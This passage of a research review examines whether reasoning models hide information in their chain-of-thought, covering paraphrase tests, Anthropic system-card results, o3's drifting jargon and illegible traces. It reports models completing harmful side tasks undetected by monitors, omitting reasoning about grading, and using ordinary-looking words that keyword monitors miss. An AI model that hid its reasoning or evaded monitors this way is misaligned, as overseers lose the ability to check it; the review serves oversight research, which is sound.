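| After the second −2 | "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." | "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation." | "Let's double-check this computation." |
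| After the third −2 | "I think I made an error" | "This is wrong. Let's try something different." | "This is wrong. Let's start over from the beginning." |

The paraphrase of the whole trace makes an exact value approximate. More seriously, right after the correct answer, it changes a double-check into a statement that there is an error. At the end of the excerpt, both paraphrases change a possible mistake in the checkpoint's reasoning into a definite one, although the checkpoint had not made a mistake.

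The rule about changing course probably caused this. The paraphraser had to write something like "this is wrong" when the reasoning started a new approach, and "Actually, hang on" sounds like the start of one. The same thing happened in a geometry problem about a rectangle, where the checkpoint had only written that it was making things too complicated. The chunked paraphrase of that problem also contains the sentence "This doesn't help with X", although the problem has no X. The paraphraser seems to have copied a placeholder from its instructions.

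The copy trained on paraphrases also learned the phrase "This is wrong." On the csc 330° problem, it writes the phrase after working out the correct coordinates of the angle on the unit circle. It then states the same values and rejects them again, this time giving the false reason that cosine should be negative in the fourth quadrant.

A single excerpt can't show how often this happened. But teaching a model to reject correct results should lower its accuracy, and so should removing a hidden code. Accuracy hardly changed, so the simplest explanation is that neither effect was large. However, declaring an error also prompts the model to check its work, and the extra checks may have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

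### Why similar scores might still hide a code

Roger acknowledges that the paraphraser may not have removed every code, despite the standard phrases and random sampling. Later evidence strengthens this concern. When Anwar and colleagues planted six known codes in summaries of loan applications, a paraphraser using their adapted prompt left five wholly or largely intact, including two meaning-level codes. But that paraphraser was a different model, and they note that a loan summary probably offers more ways to hide information in its meaning than a math trace does.

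One reader worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might also have learned the code and reproduced it in the paraphrases. Roger thought this was very unlikely but agreed that it would be better to try other paraphrasers. The options were limited because it was very hard to get the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to paraphrase long texts.

If the paraphrases use a style that is rare in pretraining data, the base model may have trouble learning it and score lower for that reason alone. Roger tried to prevent this by asking for very common formats, such as plain English and LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics.

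Style can also raise scores. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that human-written reasoning became slightly easier for a base model to predict after a language model paraphrased it, with perplexity falling from 3.996 to 3.873. A model with 9 billion parameters also did better on MATH-500 after training on the paraphrases than after training on the originals. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's uniform style was similarly easy to learn, this could have made up for the loss of a code, leaving the two scores about equal. That would be quite a coincidence, especially since the scores were also similar for the weaker base models. This explanation is also less likely here because a model wrote the original reasoning, which was therefore probably closer than human text to what the base model would write.

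Roger also cautions that a code may have helped the checkpoint discover good methods during reinforcement learning, which it then wrote out in readable steps. Even a perfect paraphrase would pass those methods on, so the new copy could do better than a model that had never used a code. Roger compares this to DeepSeek's models, where training a large model with reinforcement learning and then having a small model imitate its traces seems to take less data than using reinforcement learning on the small model directly. Roger thinks high accuracy after paraphrasing would still be surprising in this case, because the code would have to be useful for learning but unnecessary afterwards.

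The experiment tests whether the readable text is enough to teach a base model to solve these problems. It does not directly test how the checkpoint uses its own traces. The checkpoint could be using a code even if the readable steps would have been enough without it. Similar scores are therefore evidence against a code whose removal would make the answers worse, but not against one that duplicates the visible reasoning.

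### The choice of math and the thinking budget

Some readers doubted that math was a good place to look for hidden reasoning, since a model has no reason to conceal how it solves an equation. One asked why a model would develop a code at all unless training penalized long traces. Roger replied that a test of this kind requires traces that greatly improve accuracy, and math is the main area where they do. He added that AI companies use reinforcement learning heavily on math and programming, so if models learn codes because English is an inefficient way to reason, these are among the most likely places for codes to appear.

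Length matters to this argument because a code is most useful when space is short. Users can control how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces are, and this was already true of the early checkpoint. But the experiment used only traces from runs with a relatively high thinking budget, the limit on how much a model may write before it answers. The results therefore provide little evidence about traces in which the model had to be brief. Roger thought they mostly ruled out the view that even mild control over length would lead to a lot of hidden reasoning, but agreed that repeating the experiment with smaller budgets would be interesting.

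Another reader was more interested in cases where training gives a model a reason to hide something, for example by penalizing traces that mention cheating on a programming task. Roger agreed that a model trained against a strong monitor of its traces would have been more interesting to study.

### Paraphrasing while the model reasons

In the discussion, a reader returned to the design Roger had set aside, arguing that paraphrasing Claude's text every paragraph or so would be more convincing because it would test the reasoning model itself rather than a copy of its base model. If accuracy fell, researchers could train Claude to solve problems with a paraphraser constantly intervening and see whether the drop disappeared.

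Roger saw two problems with interrupting a trace to paraphrase it. It is hard to decide where to interrupt, because the natural unit is a large paragraph but a math trace may put every equation on its own line. The effects of repeated paraphrasing also accumulate, because the model starts to imitate the style of the paraphrases and the paraphraser then rewrites that imitation. The text may therefore get worse for reasons unrelated to any hidden code.

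Roger suggested two experiments that would reduce the distraction. The first would train a model on traces split into marked chunks, with a random number of the opening chunks already paraphrased, so that the model would be used to the interruptions before the real test. However, the model might learn a paraphrased version of the code during this training. The second would train the model on marked chunks without any paraphrasing. The model would then be used to the chunks but not to the paraphraser's style. The reader preferred the second experiment.

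*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), a study of open models, comes closest to a test with a control for distraction. The researchers took traces by nine reasoning models on 600 math problems that all nine could solve. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and had another model paraphrase everything before the cut. The original model then continued from the paraphrase, eight times for each trace. They counted a trace as a success if at least five of the eight continuations gave the correct answer.

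As controls, von Recum and colleagues disturbed the trace in six other ways. For example, they replaced the last step before the cut with a paragraph from Wikipedia, or inserted random characters until they made up a third of the trace. The models recovered from nearly every intervention, and often wrote "Wait" before returning to the problem. On math problems, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other intervention, although most models still did well. On science and logic problems, unrelated insertions did the most harm.

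Strange text alone does not explain the loss on math, since the Wikipedia paragraphs were much stranger than the paraphrases. But the comparison is uneven, because the paraphraser rewrote the entire trace up to the cut, while the other interventions changed or added only one step.

Von Recum and colleagues attribute the loss to missing expressions of doubt. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces questioned the reasoning so far, compared with about 7% in the paraphrased text and near 8% after the models took over. Seven of the nine models wrote traces 22% to 62% shorter after a paraphrase, while the other two wrote traces more than three times as long. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after the paraphrase increased the success rate by 3 points for the earliest cut and by almost nothing for the latest.

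They describe this as a sensitivity to style, but doubt is also part of a trace's content. In one of their examples, a model wonders whether there might be a simpler approach and decides to look for one. The paraphrase states that, for simplicity, it can use the simpler approach directly, which the model had not yet decided to do. Roger's paraphraser made the opposite kind of mistake when it turned a double-check into a declaration of error. Both paraphrases changed how confident the model appeared to be in its own work, which can affect accuracy even when the trace contains no hidden code.

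The timing also favors this explanation. The interventions generally did more harm when they came early. If the trace contained a code, later interventions should do more harm, as Lanham and colleagues reasoned in 2023. A change in style, however, has the most effect early, when most of the trace is still to come.

Models may also do worse because they detect changes to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open models could detect such changes. They paraphrased the first half of the trace in half of the cases. They warned the model that its reasoning might have been modified and asked it to report any modification while it finished the trace. Accuracy was usually not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance, and in early experiments without a warning it was no better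 than chance. When the models were told that exactly one step of a finished trace had been paraphrased, they identified that step less than 10% of the time on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

Paraphrasing is therefore unlikely to lower accuracy by making these models suspicious. It can still affect them without their reporting it. For example, the models that von Recum and colleagues tested continued in the more confident style of the paraphrases. Neither study paraphrased a trace repeatedly as the model wrote it, and neither included Claude. Napa and colleagues note that the companies that make the leading closed models do not let outsiders insert text into the models' traces, so for now only Anthropic could run this test on Claude.

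## Repeats of the paraphrase test on later Claude models

Roger's 2025 experiment tested an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic has since repeated it on newer models. The company publishes the results in system cards, the documents that accompany its model releases and cover each model's abilities and risks. Anthropic writes in them that it would expect hidden codes mainly in very powerful models or after extremely large amounts of reinforcement learning, so Roger's result is weak evidence about later models.

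Four system cards published between November 2025 and May 2026 report results from the test. In each, the copy of the base model trained on paraphrased traces scored about as well as the copy trained on the originals.

### Four tests with similar scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a repeat of the test in a section titled "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking". Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.5 paraphrase 11,000 math traces from the model's reinforcement learning, excluding any that involved tool use. The two newly trained copies then attempted each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a US high school competition, 16 times at temperature 1. Each copy gave 480 answers, but to far fewer different problems than in Roger's test.

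Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, repeats the test with a new paraphraser. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, uses fewer traces and replaces AIME 2025 with an internal math benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, keeps that setup under a new title, "Ruling out encoded reasoning in the chain-of-thought".

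| Model | Traces | Paraphraser | Benchmark | Is most of the information the model uses for math readable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | AIME 2025 | "very likely" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4, new prompt | AIME 2025 | "likely" |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9,000 | Same as for Opus 4.6 | Internal math benchmark | "likely" |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 9,000 | Same as for Opus 4.6 | Internal math benchmark | "likely" |

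All four tests used 16 samples per question. Anthropic shows the accuracies only in charts, with error bars for 95% confidence intervals, and describes them in the text as "very similar". It does not say how large a gap between the two scores would count as evidence of a code.

Anthropic became slightly more cautious over time. In the first three cards, it wrote that the similar scores mean the information lost in paraphrasing did not meaningfully contribute to the model's performance. In the Opus 4.8 card, it wrote only that the scores suggest this. The weaker verb is more accurate, because similar scores do not rule out a hidden code.

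### Changes to the method

The most important change was replacing the Sonnet 3.5 paraphraser with Claude Sonnet 4 and an updated prompt. Anthropic reports that the new paraphraser repeats large chunks of the original text less often. The old one must therefore have copied some long passages, and any code in them would have reached the model trained on the paraphrases. This weakens the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, but it is hard to judge by how much because Anthropic does not report how often either paraphraser copied text.

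The Opus 4.6 result is somewhat reassuring. If the paraphraser's copying had preserved a code that the models needed, the gap between the scores should have widened once it copied less. The gap apparently did not widen, although the model had also changed. But a Claude model still did the paraphrasing each time, so the repeats do not rule out that a related model might recognize a code and reproduce it.

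Anthropic also cut the replies that followed the traces down to the final boxed answer. This probably made the test stricter, because a full reply would have contained the checkpoint's own explanation in its original wording, and the copy trained on paraphrased traces could have learned from it.

In the Opus 4.5 test, the copy trained on original traces scored slightly lower than the checkpoint that had written them. Anthropic mentions the shortened replies as a possible reason. The small size of the drop helps to answer Anwar and colleagues' objection that a base model might not learn a code from so few examples. The copy learned nearly everything the checkpoint needed for these problems, so if that had included a code, paraphrasing should have lowered the score.

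In the Mythos Preview test, Anthropic used the same effort level for three evaluations, presumably those of the checkpoint and the two copies. The effort level controls how extensively the model reasons. If it had varied, one copy might have made up for a weaker method by reasoning longer.

Anthropic gives no reason for replacing AIME 2025. The most likely reason is that the problems had become too easy, since the capability results in the Mythos Preview card leave out AIME and include USAMO 2026, a harder competition. When a model solves nearly every problem, losing a code hidden in its reasoning may hardly affect its score. But outsiders can't see how many problems an internal benchmark has or how difficult they are, which makes it harder for them to judge how large an effect the test could have missed.

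### Testing before training ends

In all four cases, Anthropic ran the test on an earlier snapshot of the model while training continued, because the test takes a lot of resources. Anthropic expects the results to hold for the released models because a hidden code in the reasoning would probably develop gradually. In the two most recent of the four cards, it adds that most of the reinforcement learning had already taken place when it saved the snapshot.

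This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't specify what "most" means, and it could be anything from just over half to nearly all of the training. A gradual process could also have been too weak to affect accuracy when the snapshot was taken, but become useful later.

### Rewards that depended on the traces

Training can also change traces directly. If the reward depends on what a model writes in its trace, the model may learn to omit or rephrase things without changing how it acts. Anthropic tries to avoid this. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 card stating that reinforcement learning had not rewarded or penalized the content of the model's reasoning. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

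In the original edition of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported that a technical error had let the reward take the trace into account in under 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user had asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Anthropic refers readers to a separate risk update for the pressures on Mythos Preview's traces. It put the share of affected episodes for Opus 4.8 at roughly 0.1%, more than ten times the figure it first gave for Opus 4.6.

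These shares are small, but the paraphrase test probably wouldn't reveal any damage. For Opus 4.6, the affected episodes concerned misuse and tended to come late in training, while the test used math traces from a snapshot saved before training ended. A model could learn to censor its reasoning about dangerous requests and still write its math reasoning in plain English.

After the errors in training Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran other tests to see whether its traces had become harder to monitor. In one, based on work by Chen and colleagues, researchers give the model a rule for writing its trace, such as avoiding a certain word, while it answers difficult questions. A model that can control its trace this way may also be able to hide important information from a monitor. Opus 4.8 followed these rules less often than most recent Claude models, which Anthropic took as a mildly encouraging sign.

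Anthropic's first measurement understated how well Opus 4.8 could control its trace. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the model succeeded much more often with better prompts. When the institute had full access to the traces and ran both models at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 succeeded 30% of the time, still below Mythos Preview's 78%.

The other test, by Guan and colleagues, uses math and physics questions that have a limited number of known solution methods. Another model checks whether the trace mentions one of them. If a model answers correctly without mentioning any, it has either left the key step out of the trace or found a new method. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned a known method about as often as other Claude models. This test complements the paraphrase test because it can detect reasoning that is missing from the trace. Guan and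 colleagues also tested interventions on the model, looking for changes in its behavior, but the effects on recent Claude models were too small to be informative.

### Learning from earlier models' traces

The training data for Opus 4.5 included some reasoning by earlier models. Before the reinforcement learning of Opus 4.6, Anthropic taught it to reason by training it on traces from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5.

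This could help keep traces readable, since the new model starts by imitating ordinary-looking reasoning instead of developing its own style. It could also pass on a code, since a model trained on traces that contain one would not have to discover it by trial and error. The test on Opus 4.5, in which the paraphraser copied more of the original text, is therefore also relevant to Opus 4.6.

Passing traces from one model to the next could also spread the effects of training errors. Anthropic says that none of Opus 4.5's rewards depended on its reasoning, so its traces should not have carried such effects into Opus 4.6.

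### Information that never reaches the trace

A model can also hide its reasoning by not writing it down. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic cautions that even if the model doesn't write in a hidden code, it may not always include information that matters for monitoring in its reasoning trace.

The SHADE-Arena results in the Opus 4.6 card show why this caution is necessary. In SHADE-Arena, researchers tell a model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. When the monitor read its reasoning, Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts, more often than earlier models. Both models had passed the paraphrase test with similar results on math, so the test did not reveal this difference.

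Anthropic found a less deliberate example in the training of Opus 4.8. For tens of thousands of training episodes, it used a tool to translate the model's internal states into short descriptions. In around 5% of the episodes, the descriptions indicated that the model was considering how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Anthropic calls this evidence preliminary. If the descriptions are accurate, the model considered grading without writing about it, so paraphrasing its text could not have revealed this.

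### Later cards without the test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June, does not include the paraphrase test. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic kept the tests of control over the trace and of known solution methods, but does not explain why it dropped the paraphrase test.

This was an unfortunate time to drop the paraphrase test. Anthropic had described the traces of all four earlier models as consistently understandable, but it found those of Mythos 5 denser and harder to interpret, with more jargon and, on rare occasions, almost completely illegible passages. The worst passages came from a card puzzle used in reinforcement learning. Near the end of training, the model started the puzzle in understandable language, but in most episodes with long reasoning, the text gradually became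 incomprehensible. Anthropic also disclosed that technical errors had again let training act on the content of the traces, in "a small fraction of episodes".

The usual version of the test might have missed these passages anyway, because Anthropic saw them in a few training environments, during long attempts, and the earlier tests used only math traces without tools. The passages would also be difficult to paraphrase, because a paraphraser can't preserve a meaning it can't interpret. If accuracy fell, researchers would not know whether the paraphraser had destroyed a code or misinterpreted the shorthand. Still, a test on the model's math traces would have shown whether the earlier results held for a model with a noticeably different style.

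The UK AI Security Institute also tested an early version of Mythos 5 and concluded that it would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. In the institute's sabotage tests, the model could often complete both the main task and the harmful one without reasoning in its trace, although its attacks then tended to be less subtle. Anthropic agrees that Mythos 5 is probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but in its own tests the model was as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview or slightly easier.

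The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists no paraphrase test and no section on how well people can monitor the model's traces. It does list SHADE-Arena, which can show whether a model gets better at hiding a harmful task from a monitor, but not whether it does so by leaving things out or encoding them in its wording.

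## Strange-looking tokens as code, shorthand or noise

Most of the traces in Anthropic's paraphrase tests read as ordinary English, so the results have little bearing on text that looks odd, such as the illegible passages Mythos 5 wrote in its card puzzle. Models from other companies have written odd traces since early 2025. Some traces switch languages mid-sentence or leave out most of the grammar. Others repeat words unrelated to the problem, and a few look like random strings.

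Readers may suspect that strange-looking tokens are a code, but such a code would be poorly hidden. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) distinguishes openly illegible reasoning from steganographic reasoning, which also has to look innocent. A monitor can easily flag illegible text, but that doesn't show whether the text contributes to the answer.

### Samples from different models

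| Model | Sample | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | "verify420261 /1014161 yes" | 420,261 ÷ 101 = 4,161, as expected |
| GPT-6 Astra | "so sum3" | So a + b + c = 3 |
| o3 | "using code to compute is parted of conversation—they may monitor" | Running code is part of the conversation, which someone may be monitoring |
| GPT-5 | "Ear illusions." | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-R1 | "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern" | None apparent |

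Clipped grammar is the easiest kind of strange-looking text to read. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared how several models express the same step and found that Astra's text was the shortest and the hardest to compress. Astra leaves out words, symbols and sometimes spaces. It also uses facts without stating them. In a chemistry problem, it adds 48, 18 and 36 valence electrons without explaining the numbers. A chemist can work out that the electrons come from 12 carbon atoms with four each, 18 hydrogen atoms with one each and six oxygen atoms with six each.

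Switching languages is also fairly easy to interpret. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, an early version of R1 trained without example traces to imitate, mixed English and Chinese. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them, but they were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

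The best-known odd words come from o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI and Apollo found that it used "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" far more often than ordinary web text does. In its answers to GPQA science questions, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common. The Decoder reported that some of o3's unusual terms had fairly stable meanings, such as "watchers" for human overseers. Others, including "illusions" and "overshadow", changed meaning between passages and often appeared in cryptic phrases such as "disclaim illusions".

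o3 used the odd words more often in the science questions than in tests of whether it would scheme against its developers. This is evidence against the idea that it used them mainly to hide bad intentions, although they could still have carried information about the science. GPT-5 uses some of the same words. In a GPT-5 trace published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, stray punctuation also appears where words should be.

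The effect varies widely between model families. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the researcher nostalgebraist describes R1's traces as usually fluent throughout, while o3's often start strange but readable and then become incomprehensible. Nostalgebraist also found traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Claude traces were also mostly readable before Mythos 5. These are one person's impressions, but *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports trouble reproducing the effect in open models.

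### Four explanations

The odd text may be encoded content, which carries information that the model uses but that a human reader cannot recover from the ordinary meaning of the words. It may also be shorthand, which has an ordinary meaning that someone who knows the subject and the model's habits could write out in full.

Strange tokens may also be harmless drift, since outcome-based reinforcement learning also strengthens odd words that merely accompany correct answers. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a model for writing code, describes something like this. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training. Later it could increase again, because some attempts succeeded despite containing gibberish, and training reinforced those attempts, gibberish included.

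Meta stopped the increase by discarding any attempt that contained a rare token the model had given an extremely low probability. The cutoff was about one seventh of the probability the token would have if the model picked from its vocabulary at random. A token this unlikely suggests an unlucky draw, after which the model continues from text that no longer makes sense.

Finally, the company hosting the model may be causing the strange tokens. Anyone can host an open model, and hosts often round its weights to fewer digits to save memory. A setup mistake can damage the output even when the original model works well. The damage should appear in final answers as well as traces.

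| Explanation | Odd passages deleted | Odd passages replaced with a plain translation | Same model on a correct setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded content | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays low | Odd passages remain |
| Shorthand | Accuracy falls | Accuracy recovers | Odd passages remain |
| Harmless drift | No change | No change | Odd passages remain |
| Serving error | No change or a rise | No change or a rise | Odd passages disappear |

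A single trace can contain more than one of code, shorthand and noise. A commenter on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* predicted that experiments would seem to contradict each other. In some, the model would ignore its gibberish. In others, it would use the gibberish but plain text would work equally well, and in others, removing the gibberish would reduce performance. The commenter suggested that all three could happen if models learn by accident to use whatever odd text training leaves in place.

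### Jose's test and the rerun

Arun Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* is the most widely cited evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. For the main test of R1, Jose used 100 GPQA questions without their answer choices, which makes them harder, and sampled three replies to each. GPT-4o scored each trace for illegibility. R1 averaged 4.30 and R1-Zero 4.59. QwQ, at 3.78, and smaller models distilled from R1, at about 3.3, were somewhat more legible.

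Jose also removed the illegible parts of traces and made the models answer from the legible parts alone. Accuracy dropped considerably, which suggested that the models had been using the illegible text. In another experiment, Jose sampled 100 replies to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. For many individual questions, however, the two were noticeably correlated, positively for some and negatively for others.

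nostalgebraist suspected a serving error, because R1's gibberish resembled the output of badly configured hosts. Jose's requests for R1 had gone to a host called Targon. nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same questions with another host, Novita. Both apparently rounded the weights to the same precision.

| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
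| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The Targon figures come from nostalgebraist's analysis of Jose's files. Jose's paper gives a higher share of traces scoring 7 or more (29.4%), and nostalgebraist could not find out why the two figures differ. The difference between hosts is very large either way. No Novita trace scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 mainly had repetitive explanations and difficult chemical notation.

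On the questions where Targon's traces were least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This probably overstates the difference, because nostalgebraist chose the questions on which Targon did especially badly. But Novita also gave fewer wrong answers overall. If the gibberish had been an efficient private language, the host that produced it should have done better.

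Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results, leaving some of the paper's claims without good evidence. Jose wrote that testing each host's accuracy first would have been better than relying on its label. Others had also pointed out that GPT-4o gave some legible traces poor scores because they were hard to follow.

Jose withdrew only some claims. Jose thought the results for Qwen models such as QwQ might depend less on the host, but was not confident of this. Jose also argued that illegible reasoning can help a model even if legible reasoning would help it more, and nostalgebraist agreed. The rerun shows that R1 does better when it writes legibly. nostalgebraist suspects that R1 would do about as well if it had to stop as soon as its text became illegible, but did not test this.

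This makes the deletion result hard to interpret. The models may have made some use of the odd passages, but a faulty host probably produced many of them, at least for R1. A model can also rely on damaged text because that text contains the only copy of an intermediate result. The drop would then show that the model needed the result, not that it had developed its own language.

Another researcher gave QwQ complete traces and sampled several answers from each. Less legible traces led to correct answers more often, but this difference disappeared after controlling for length. Comparing legible and illegible traces without controlling for length can therefore make a benefit of longer reasoning look like a benefit of strange words.

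### How o3's vocabulary changed during training

Serving errors cannot explain o3's vocabulary, because OpenAI runs the model itself and saw some of the words become more common during training. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of o3 checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers looked at how the model used "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five tests of its honesty and willingness to follow rules.

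o3 rarely used these words early in training. Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to someone or something outside the story, such as a person monitoring the model or a program grading it. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for nearly anything related to safety or evaluation. In these five tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

This looks like shorthand with a shifting vocabulary. OpenAI's researchers were able to translate the words, but finding them took extensive manual review because "scoreboard" looks far less suspicious than "disclaim illusions". A monitor that searched for words such as "evaluation" would have missed some of this reasoning. A few ordinary words with new meanings may therefore be a bigger problem for monitoring than obvious gibberish.

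The repeated strings of odd words seem to have a different origin. Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the study, says they were much rarer before safety training, which included fine-tuning on example traces. This surprised Schoen. OpenAI has released only a few traces from the earlier stage. If Schoen is right, reinforcement learning changed the meanings of some words, but later training on examples produced most of the repeated strings.

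nostalgebraist asked o3 to work out the meaning of a string of its own odd words. The model tried counting letters and finding synonyms, and then fell into a loop in which it wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times. After leaving the loop, it tried shifting the alphabet. It never remarked on the resemblance between the loop and the phrase it was studying. Schoen objects that a model may be able to use words in its reasoning that it cannot explain on request. That is a fair objection, but Schoen agrees that the identical repetitions probably have no function.

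### Theorems about language drift

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (October 2026), Sullivan and Koller studied whether outcome-based reinforcement learning could cause drift by itself, and compared it with supervised fine-tuning on example solutions.

They treat a model π as a probability distribution over pairs of a trace z and an answer y for each question x. P is the corresponding distribution for human language. They define language drift as the average, over questions, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

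LD(π) = 𝔼ₓ [ Σ P(z, y | x) · ln ( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

The sum runs over all traces and answers. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do. It is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to anything a person might write.

Their first theorem states that reinforcement learning allows unlimited drift. The proof uses an imaginary model π\* that always writes the trace a person would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Sullivan and Koller mix it with the starting model π₀:

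πₙ = π₀ / (n + 1) + (1 − 1 / (n + 1)) · π\*

As n grows, the expected reward never falls below its starting value, but the probability of any other trace approaches zero. Drift therefore grows without limit, and the reward does not penalize it.

The proof assumes that the model can give the best answer after any trace, however useless. Real transformers can't do this on problems that need long serial calculations, so a useless trace would lower the reward on those problems. The theorem therefore shows that the reward doesn't directly require readable language, but not that a real model could drift arbitrarily far from it and still solve hard problems.

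Under the second theorem, drift from supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit because the model has to stay close to a fixed set of examples. But the limit depends on how much more likely a text can be in human language than in the training data, and that ratio could be enormous. The theorem is therefore compatible with Schoen's account of o3, in which fine-tuning on examples made the traces stranger.

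The third theorem is the most worrying if taken at face value. Under it, loosening any limit on drift allows a higher maximum reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may be unable to keep traces easy to monitor without reducing performance on the hardest tasks.

That conclusion doesn't follow. To get the maximum reward, a model has to give the best answer every time. People sometimes give other answers, so a model that does this has infinite drift by definition, even if all its traces are in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a problem most people get wrong, a model that wrote typical human reasoning and then gave the correct answer would have changed the meaning of its words. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain English, which would be unusual for a person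 but still easy to read.

### The experiment with small models

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times on example solutions. They expected drift only when a task was new to the model, because a model that can already solve the problems doesn't need a new way of reasoning.

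The untrained models kept inventing and answering more questions after they had answered the original one. Because Qwen's first answer was often correct, much of its training consisted of learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems.

To measure drift, Sullivan and Koller gave three other small models partial traces without the question and asked them to guess the answer each trace was leading to. They compared how often the guesses matched after each kind of training. In a second version, the readers were models of the same type from the other training runs. The table shows the area between the two curves at similar accuracy, and a negative value means reinforcement learning made traces harder to read.

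| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after training on examples | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Difference in readability, other models as readers | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Difference in readability, same type of model as readers | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Llama's and Gemma's traces became harder to read, even for models trained the same way from a different random start. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction. Qwen's traces did not become harder to read, which fits their prediction. But Qwen is only one of three models, and it differed from the others in more than its familiarity with the task.

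The guessing test also measures more than language. If the decisive calculation comes in the last line of a trace, readers will guess badly from the first 80%, even if every word is clear. The models trained on examples had an advantage because they learned from human-written solutions of a kind the readers may have seen before.

The published traces are much less strange than o3's. In one problem, Llama calls the price of a $100 visit to a dog groomer "the total cost of the dog". In another, it writes 2 − 25 = 23 instead of 25 − 2 = 23. A person can understand both, and the final answers are correct. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the traces from these models drift but are not as illegible as some frontier traces.

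### The swap test

Sullivan and Koller also tested whether the models used the words in their traces or only the extra computation from writing them. They collected 128 traces from each model and sorted them into ten groups by length. For each question, they replaced the original trace with five others of similar length from different problems, one at a time, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer fell.

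The fall was significant for every model they tested. In one reinforcement learning run of each type, it averaged 0.90 for Qwen, 0.69 for Llama and 0.34 for Gemma, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest fall they reported was 0.05, for a Gemma model trained on examples.

Computation that depends only on a trace's length cannot explain this result, because the replacement traces were about as long as the originals. But the result would appear whether the model read its trace as a person does or used a code hidden in the punctuation. Suppose the model calculates in the original trace that a hall has 285 usable seats, and the replacement trace is about the price of three pairs of shoes. A model that reads plain English will lose the 285 and probably answer with the price of the shoes. A model that uses a punctuation code would also fail, because the replacement has the wrong punctuation.

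Besides removing information, the replacement steers the model towards a different answer, so the size of the fall doesn't measure how much the model needed its own trace. Rows of dots of the same length would be a more neutral replacement, but they still wouldn't distinguish plain reasoning from a code.

Researchers could learn more about private language by swapping in a trace for the same problem from another training run, one that reached the same answer by the same steps. If each run had developed its own code, a model should do worse with the other run's trace than with its own. If both runs wrote understandable shorthand, the difference should be small. Sullivan and Koller ran a similar test with readers of the same type, but they withheld the question and asked the readers to guess from incomplete traces.

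### Deleting or translating the odd passages

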